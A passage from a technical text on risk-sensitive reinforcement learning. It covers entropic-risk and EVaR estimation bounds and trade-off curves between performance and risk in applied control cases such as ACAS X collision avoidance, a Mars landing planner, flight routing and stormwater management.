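((exp(|B|) − 1)/|B|)² / ε².

The first factor is about 10 for |B| = 2, 870 for |B| = 5 and 4.9 million for |B| = 10. The exponent is 2|B|, as in Mortensen and Talebi's upper bound. Marthe's proof does not use the variance argument that halved the exponent in their bound, so it may be possible to improve this bound too.

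These results apply to a single policy whose returns the planner can observe directly. Computing a front also requires comparing policies, and the thesis does not extend the bounds to a whole MDP with estimated transition probabilities.

### What this means for EVaR

EVaR is a supremum over β, so its estimation error is at most the largest error of the entropic estimates. The uniform bound therefore also holds for EVaR, up to a constant, when the worst return has positive probability.

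EVaR is used because its true value is a lower bound on CVaR, but the estimated EVaR is also biased upward and may exceed the true CVaR. For example, if L never loses in the sample, its estimated EVaR is 0 at every α, while its true CVaR at α = 0.1 is −0.2.

As in the grid search for EVaR, stopping at some B adds an error of up to log(1/α)/|B|. At α = 0.1, keeping this error below a tenth of the range of returns requires |B| = 23, which makes the factor above about 2 × 10¹⁷. The guaranteed error shrinks only like 1/log n, so halving it requires roughly squaring the number of samples n. Marthe considers this bound impractical.

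The situation is better if the planner knows that the best β is moderate. In the first bicycle-shop example, the best β for EVaR at α = 0.1 was −0.31, and the returns spanned 20. This gives |B| = 6.2 on the scaled returns, so the factor is about 6,300 and the cut-off adds no error.

### Learning for one β or for many

Entropic-BPI, Mortensen and Talebi's algorithm, and the deep-learning method described below each take a single β as input and return one policy. The Q-learning method for quantiles described earlier learns policies for all VaR levels in one run. Essakine and Vernade suggest combining their approach with the entropic front to learn policies for VaR and CVaR, but do not develop such an algorithm.

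With a simulator, extending a guarantee from one β to many is fairly easy. Mortensen and Talebi's algorithm collects data the same way for every β, so a sample large enough for the most cautious value also works for the milder ones. For a grid of 100 values, the planner can divide δ by 100, which increases the required sample size only slightly because it depends on δ logarithmically. This would give guarantees for their step-by-step objective at each grid value, but not for every β in between. Entropic-BPI chooses its episodes for one β, so it may collect too little data where another β requires more.

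Large or continuous state spaces require neural networks, which add numerical problems. At β = −1, a return of 200 gives exp(βR) ≈ 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) avoid this by training a network to output the logarithm of the exponential value, and they also rescale and clip its updates. They tested four values of β between −1 and 1 on CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart. Their version learned an optimal policy for all four, while a network that learned the exponential value directly succeeded for only one.

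Granados and Pacheco also derive formulas for the gradient of the entropic objective, which can be used to improve a policy by adjusting its parameters. When the data come from a different policy, they use an approximate gradient and prove that small enough steps do not make the policy worse, provided the policy stores a separate action for each state. This guarantee does not cover neural networks or the amount of data the method needs. In simulated robot tasks with added risks, the method learned risk-averse policies with high returns. Each run trains a policy for one β, so approximating a front this way would take a separate run for each value.

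## Trade-off curves in applied safe control

A designer who has computed or trained several policies can plot each as a point, with performance on one axis and risk on the other. For the delivery robot in the earlier example, the front runs from (0, 0) to (4, 1) to (6, 3), where the first number is the minutes saved and the second is the expected damage in euros.

The slope shows how much time the robot gives up for a little more safety. Starting from (6, 3), it gives up one minute for each euro of damage it avoids. From (4, 1), it gives up four minutes per euro. A designer who set a limit of 1 euro and computed only the best policy for that limit would not learn that tightening it loses four times as much time per euro as loosening it gains.

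The safest end of the curve shows the lowest risk that any policy can reach. For the robot this is zero, because driving slowly on both stretches causes no damage, but in the cliff problem the agent fell in at least 3.72% of episodes under every policy. No planner could meet a stricter limit there without a different machine or route.

An existing controller may also lie inside the curve. For example, a robot that drives fast only on the second stretch would save time and reduce damage by driving fast only on the first stretch instead, so nobody has to weigh one against the other to approve the change.

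### Collision warnings in aircraft

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its logic is a large set of hand-written rules. In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) proposed replacing the rules with the solution of an MDP. The state contains the relative altitude, both vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft meet horizontally and any instruction already in force. A conflict has a fixed cost, and an alert has a cost λ.

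They varied λ from zero to one, simulated 10,000 encounters for each value, and plotted the share of encounters without a conflict against the share with an alert. Each λ corresponds to a weighted sum of conflicts and alerts, so if the solution is exact, no policy can have the same alert rate and fewer conflicts. In their simplified model, about 80% of encounters end without a conflict when the system hardly ever alerts, and up to 99% do when it alerts often.

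The computed curve fell short of the true one in places because the program used a coarse grid of altitudes and speeds. When the aircraft moved most predictably, the lowest conflict rate on the curve was 0.6%, but a simpler rule, which alerts when the estimated probability of a conflict passes a threshold, reached zero.

Kochenderfer and colleagues then compared one setting, λ = 0.1, with TCAS in a more realistic set of 500,000 encounters, generated from a model based on nine months of radar data. A near mid-air collision here means two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

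| System | Encounters with an alert | Near collisions per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 311 |
| New logic, λ = 0.1 | 13.1% | 42 |
| TCAS | 51.1% | 17 |

The new logic issues about 49 alerts for each near collision it prevents. TCAS prevents more near collisions, but it issues about 1,500 more alerts for each additional one. A single setting of the new logic isn't enough to tell whether TCAS lies inside its trade-off curve. The new logic was also at a disadvantage because it had to keep its first instruction for the whole encounter, whereas TCAS can strengthen or reverse an instruction.

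The US Federal Aviation Administration supported the development of this approach into ACAS X, a successor to TCAS. Developers compare such systems by their risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports simulations in which the ratio was 0.048 for ACAS X and 0.090 for TCAS, and ACAS X issued 40% fewer alerts. TCAS was therefore inside the trade-off curve for these two measures, since ACAS X had both a lower risk ratio and fewer alerts.

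Tuning ACAS X, however, required more than two measures. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of tuning over fifteen months, under the rule that ACAS X must do at least as well as TCAS on every measure. The first three versions issued fewer alerts than TCAS but more instructions to climb or descend, which disrupt traffic more than advice to level off. All three would have looked like improvements on a plot of collisions against alerts.

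The team raised the general cost of alerting and added a cost that grows with the difference between the advised and the current vertical speed. The final version had a risk ratio of 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS, and issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts. The paper reports a 50% fall in all alerts in its text but 59% in its abstract.

These results come from simulation, partly with recorded encounters. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that ACAS X has since become an international standard, although regulators still require TCAS. It also reports that the rate of mid-air collisions involving jet transports fell by a factor of nearly 100 between 1970 and 2025, to about one per 650 million flight hours. Air traffic control, training and TCAS all contributed to this decline, so it can't show whether the chosen point on the ACAS X curve was a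 good one. At today's 75 million flight hours a year, the current rate means one collision about every nine years, so even if ACAS X halved it, the difference would take decades to appear in the accident record.

### A landing site on Mars

Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, planned a simulated Mars landing on real terrain. The lander can correct its course three times, and each correction has a limited range and a random error. The planner minimises the distance the rover must then drive to reach several scientific targets, while keeping the probability of landing on rocks or a steep slope within a limit. The map has four million one-metre cells, and computing a solution took about three minutes on average.

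The algorithm first computes the lowest risk that any policy can achieve. If the risk limit is below this value, it reports that the problem has no solution. Otherwise it adds a penalty λ for a failed landing, finds the policy with the lowest total of driving distance and penalty, and adjusts λ until the risk meets the limit. The penalty is therefore the slope of the trade-off curve. At λ = 725 metres, the planner accepts up to 7.25 metres of extra driving to reduce the risk by one percentage point.

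| Risk limit | Risk of the chosen policy | Aims near target | λ (metres) | Reported expected drive (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | D | 725.2 | 637.81 |
| 0.1% | 0.016% | E | 801.0 | 644.82 |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | E | 910.5 | 645.54 |

When λ passes about 800, the best aiming point moves from target D to target E, which has fewer obstacles around it, and the risk drops abruptly. No value of λ gives a risk of exactly 0.1%, so a planner who allows 0.1% gets a policy with a risk of 0.016%. Another policy within the limit could shorten the drive by at most 0.67 metres. A planner who computed only the policy for a 1% limit would not have learned that driving about 7 metres farther, roughly 1%, makes a failed landing 60 times less likely.

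Here the policy and its risk jump while the trade-off rate stays at about 800 metres, whereas at the robot's corner the rate jumps while the policy stays the same.

The reported distances are consistent with the values of λ if the last column shows the objective that the algorithm maximises over λ, which is lower than the expected drive by λ times the unused part of the risk limit. Adding this difference back gives expected drives of 637.88, 645.49 and 645.55 metres, so the last two differ by about 5 centimetres. If the column showed expected drives, the last two rows would differ by 0.72 metres for only 0.0066 percentage points of risk. The distance given up per percentage point of risk reduction would then rise 15-fold between those rows, which the values of λ rule out.

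The planner also seems to count a crash as a drive of zero metres, since its map gives unsafe cells only the penalty λ. If so, crashes lower the average drive of a riskier policy. Among successful landings alone, the average drive is about 644.3 metres for D and 645.6 for E, so the safer target adds only 1.3 metres. A designer should check how the performance axis treats failures before using the slope to estimate how much performance a safer policy gives up.

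Mission planners can also vary the vehicle's design. Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram had earlier modelled a proposed 2018 rover's landing and drive as four successive decisions with a limit on the risk of mission failure (*A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach*). They solved the problem for several designs to compare the benefits of more precise landing and better driving.

### Fifteen risk levels, four routes

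*Risk Aversion in Markov Decision Processes via Near-Optimal Chernoff Bounds* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) applies what amounts to EVaR optimisation to air travel. A state is an airport and a time, and the traveller either takes the next flight or waits. The cost is the total travel time, and delay probabilities come from US on-time records for February 2011. Moldovan and Abbeel computed the best policy for each of 500 pairs of airports at 15 risk levels, from α = 1, which minimises the mean, to α = 0, which minimises the worst case.

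For a trip from Shreveport, Louisiana, to Rafael Hernández Airport in Puerto Rico, the 15 levels gave only four different policies. The table shows the route under each policy if every flight is on time. The durations account for the two-hour time difference.

| α | Departure | Connections | Scheduled duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1 | 15:45 | Dallas, Orlando | 9 h 1 min |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 10:46 | Atlanta, Newark | 10 h 14 min |
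| 0.2 | 12:35 | Dallas, Orlando | 12 h 11 min |
| 0 to 0.1 | 12:35 | Dallas, New Orleans, New York | 13 h 45 min |

The first policy has the lowest mean journey time, 12 hours and 21 minutes. This is more than three hours above its scheduled duration, and there is an 8% chance that the journey takes 22 hours. Under the most cautious policy, the journey takes less than 16 hours and 19 minutes with 99% probability. The third policy uses the same flights from Dallas onwards as the first, but the traveller reaches Dallas over three hours earlier. Its extra safety comes entirely from the longer wait there, which is nearly five hours instead of 1 hour and 40 minutes.

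The sweep also shows that the traveller gets the same route whether α is 0.3 or 0.9, so there is no need to decide between them. Some trips offer little choice. Of 200 randomly chosen pairs of airports, 72 had only two distinct policies, and in 41 of those 72 pairs, one of the airports had only one or two flights a day.

The evidence for these routes was calculated from historical records, not from test flights. The method returns only the policy with the best EVaR at each risk level. Front selection, which came later, would let a traveller who cares about the 99th percentile of travel time compare the routes directly on that measure.

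### Safe water levels before a storm

A risk sweep can also compare starting conditions. *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues, 2021) studies a simulated stormwater system in which a valve controls the flow between two tanks. The cost of an episode is the greatest height by which the water exceeds a tank's limit during two hours of runoff. A starting state belongs to the safe set for α and r if some policy keeps the average cost over the worst α share of outcomes at or below r.

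The exact problem is hard, so they use an upper bound,

CVaR_α(max g_t) ≤ (1/γ) log[ (1/α) E Σ exp(γ g_t) ],

where g_t is the excess height at step t and γ is a parameter that the designer chooses. Larger costs are worse here, so CVaR averages the upper tail. The risk level enters only through the factor 1/α, so the same policy minimises the bound at every level. Chapman and colleagues therefore solve one MDP and obtain safe sets for five levels between 0.99 and 0.001.

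This saves computation, but it means the sweep doesn't offer a choice of policies. It shows how much lower the water must be at the start if the designer wants to be more cautious, and how much room one tank must have if the other is fairly full. With γ = 22 per foot, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the bound by (log 50)/22, or 0.18 feet, for every starting state.

The bound is cautious and certifies only 66% to 84% of the starting states that appear safe when the same policy's CVaR is estimated by simulation. A different policy might make still more states safe. A follow-up, *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (2021), solves the original CVaR problem instead of the bound.

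### One learned policy for many cost limits

When a problem is too large for dynamic programming, designers can train a neural network to choose the actions. They can get a whole trade-off curve from one training run by giving the network the cost limit as an input along with the state. The training program draws a different limit for each episode and penalises costs with a multiplier for that limit. It raises the multiplier when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below, much as the Mars planner adjusts λ. The user can then change the limit without retraining the network.

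The resulting curve only approximates the true front, because training only approximates the best policy for each limit. Suppose the delivery robot's network receives limits of 1 and 2 euros. With the first limit, it saves 3.6 minutes with an average damage of 1.1 euros, which exceeds the limit. With the second, it saves 4.4 minutes with an average damage of 1.8 euros. Policies on the true front save more time for the same damage, 4.1 and 4.8 minutes. The slope between the network's two points is 1.14 minutes per euro, while the true slope in this range is 1.

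Approximation affects the four readings differently. If a learned policy beats an existing controller on both measures, the controller lies inside the true front, even if training was imperfect. If no learned policy beats it, a better controller may still exist. The safest learned policy shows that its risk level is achievable, but a better-trained one might be safer. The front's slope and the jumps in it are the least reliable readings, because they depend on small differences between neighbouring policies, and a network that responds smoothly to the risk limit tends to round off the front's corners.

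An exact solver can limit this doubt. For any nonnegative multiplier λ, the maximum of reward minus λ times cost, plus λ times the limit, is an upper bound on the reward of every policy within the limit. Ono and colleagues used this bound to guarantee that their landing policy for the 1% limit was within 0.07 metres of the best. A trained network doesn't supply such a bound, because nobody knows whether it has found the maximum. A designer can still solve a small version of the problem exactly, or train separate policies for a few limits and see whether they do better.

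The designer should plot the cost each policy incurs in fresh test episodes rather than the limit it was given. If the cost comes from rare accidents, measuring it takes the large samples discussed in the previous section. Limiting the average cost also does not limit the worst outcomes.

### Objections to choosing from a curve

A curve covers only the hazards in its model. The failure risk of 0.0094% in the Mars example includes only landings on rocks and steep slopes. Operators of the real Mars rovers decided whether to correct the course before entry by checking whether the probability of a safe landing was above 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. If other causes add a risk of even 1%, moving from the second policy in the table to the third lowers the total only from about 1.016% to 1.009%. In the flight example, delays depend only on the airport and the time, so the model cannot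 represent a snowstorm that disrupts a whole region for a day.

ACAS X had a gap of this kind because its developers had not modelled approaches to parallel runways, where aircraft fly close together on purpose. In these encounters, the 2012 version issued 2,783 more alerts than TCAS, an increase of over a third. The reported risk ratio of TCAS was 5.5% in 2010, 9.0% in 2012 and 3.6% in 2013, so it makes sense to compare systems only within the same simulation. The axes may also affect each other. Katz and colleagues warn that unnecessary alerts can make pilots trust the system less, and a pilot who ignores an alert gets no protection from it.

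A single optimum depends on the same model as the curve, so this dependence is no reason to prefer the single optimum. With a curve, the designer can at least recompute everything under different assumptions and see whether the chosen policy still does well. In 2012, optimising the ACAS X table took about ten minutes on a desktop computer, and the developers later made a separate table for parallel approaches. Recomputing doesn't help with hazards that nobody has thought of, which designers learn about when the system is in use. In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted the one from TCAS. The TCAS logic handled this case badly.

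Another worry is that showing designers the full curve tempts them towards the risky end, where performance looks best. An organisation can guard against this by setting a minimum standard before anyone sees the curve, as the ACAS X team did with its rule about TCAS. A fixed limit without a curve has a similar weakness, because an optimiser uses up the risk it is allowed. With a limit of 1%, the Mars planner chose a risk of 0.990%, although a far safer landing site would have added only a few metres of driving. The curve shows that safer option, but it also shows a manager how much performance a looser limit would gain.

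Someone must still choose a point on the curve, and no calculation settles how many false alarms a prevented collision is worth. Fixing the weights in advance requires the same judgement. Katz and colleagues note that the ACAS X costs need careful tuning to balance safety and disruption, and Holland and colleagues describe experts who ranked the shortcomings of each version and changed the costs to address them. The curve shows how many more alerts are needed to prevent each further near collision, so other people can dispute the choice. In the 2010 comparison, anyone who preferred TCAS to the new logic was accepting about 1,500 more alerts for each further near collision prevented, and pilots, airlines and regulators could each say whether they agreed.
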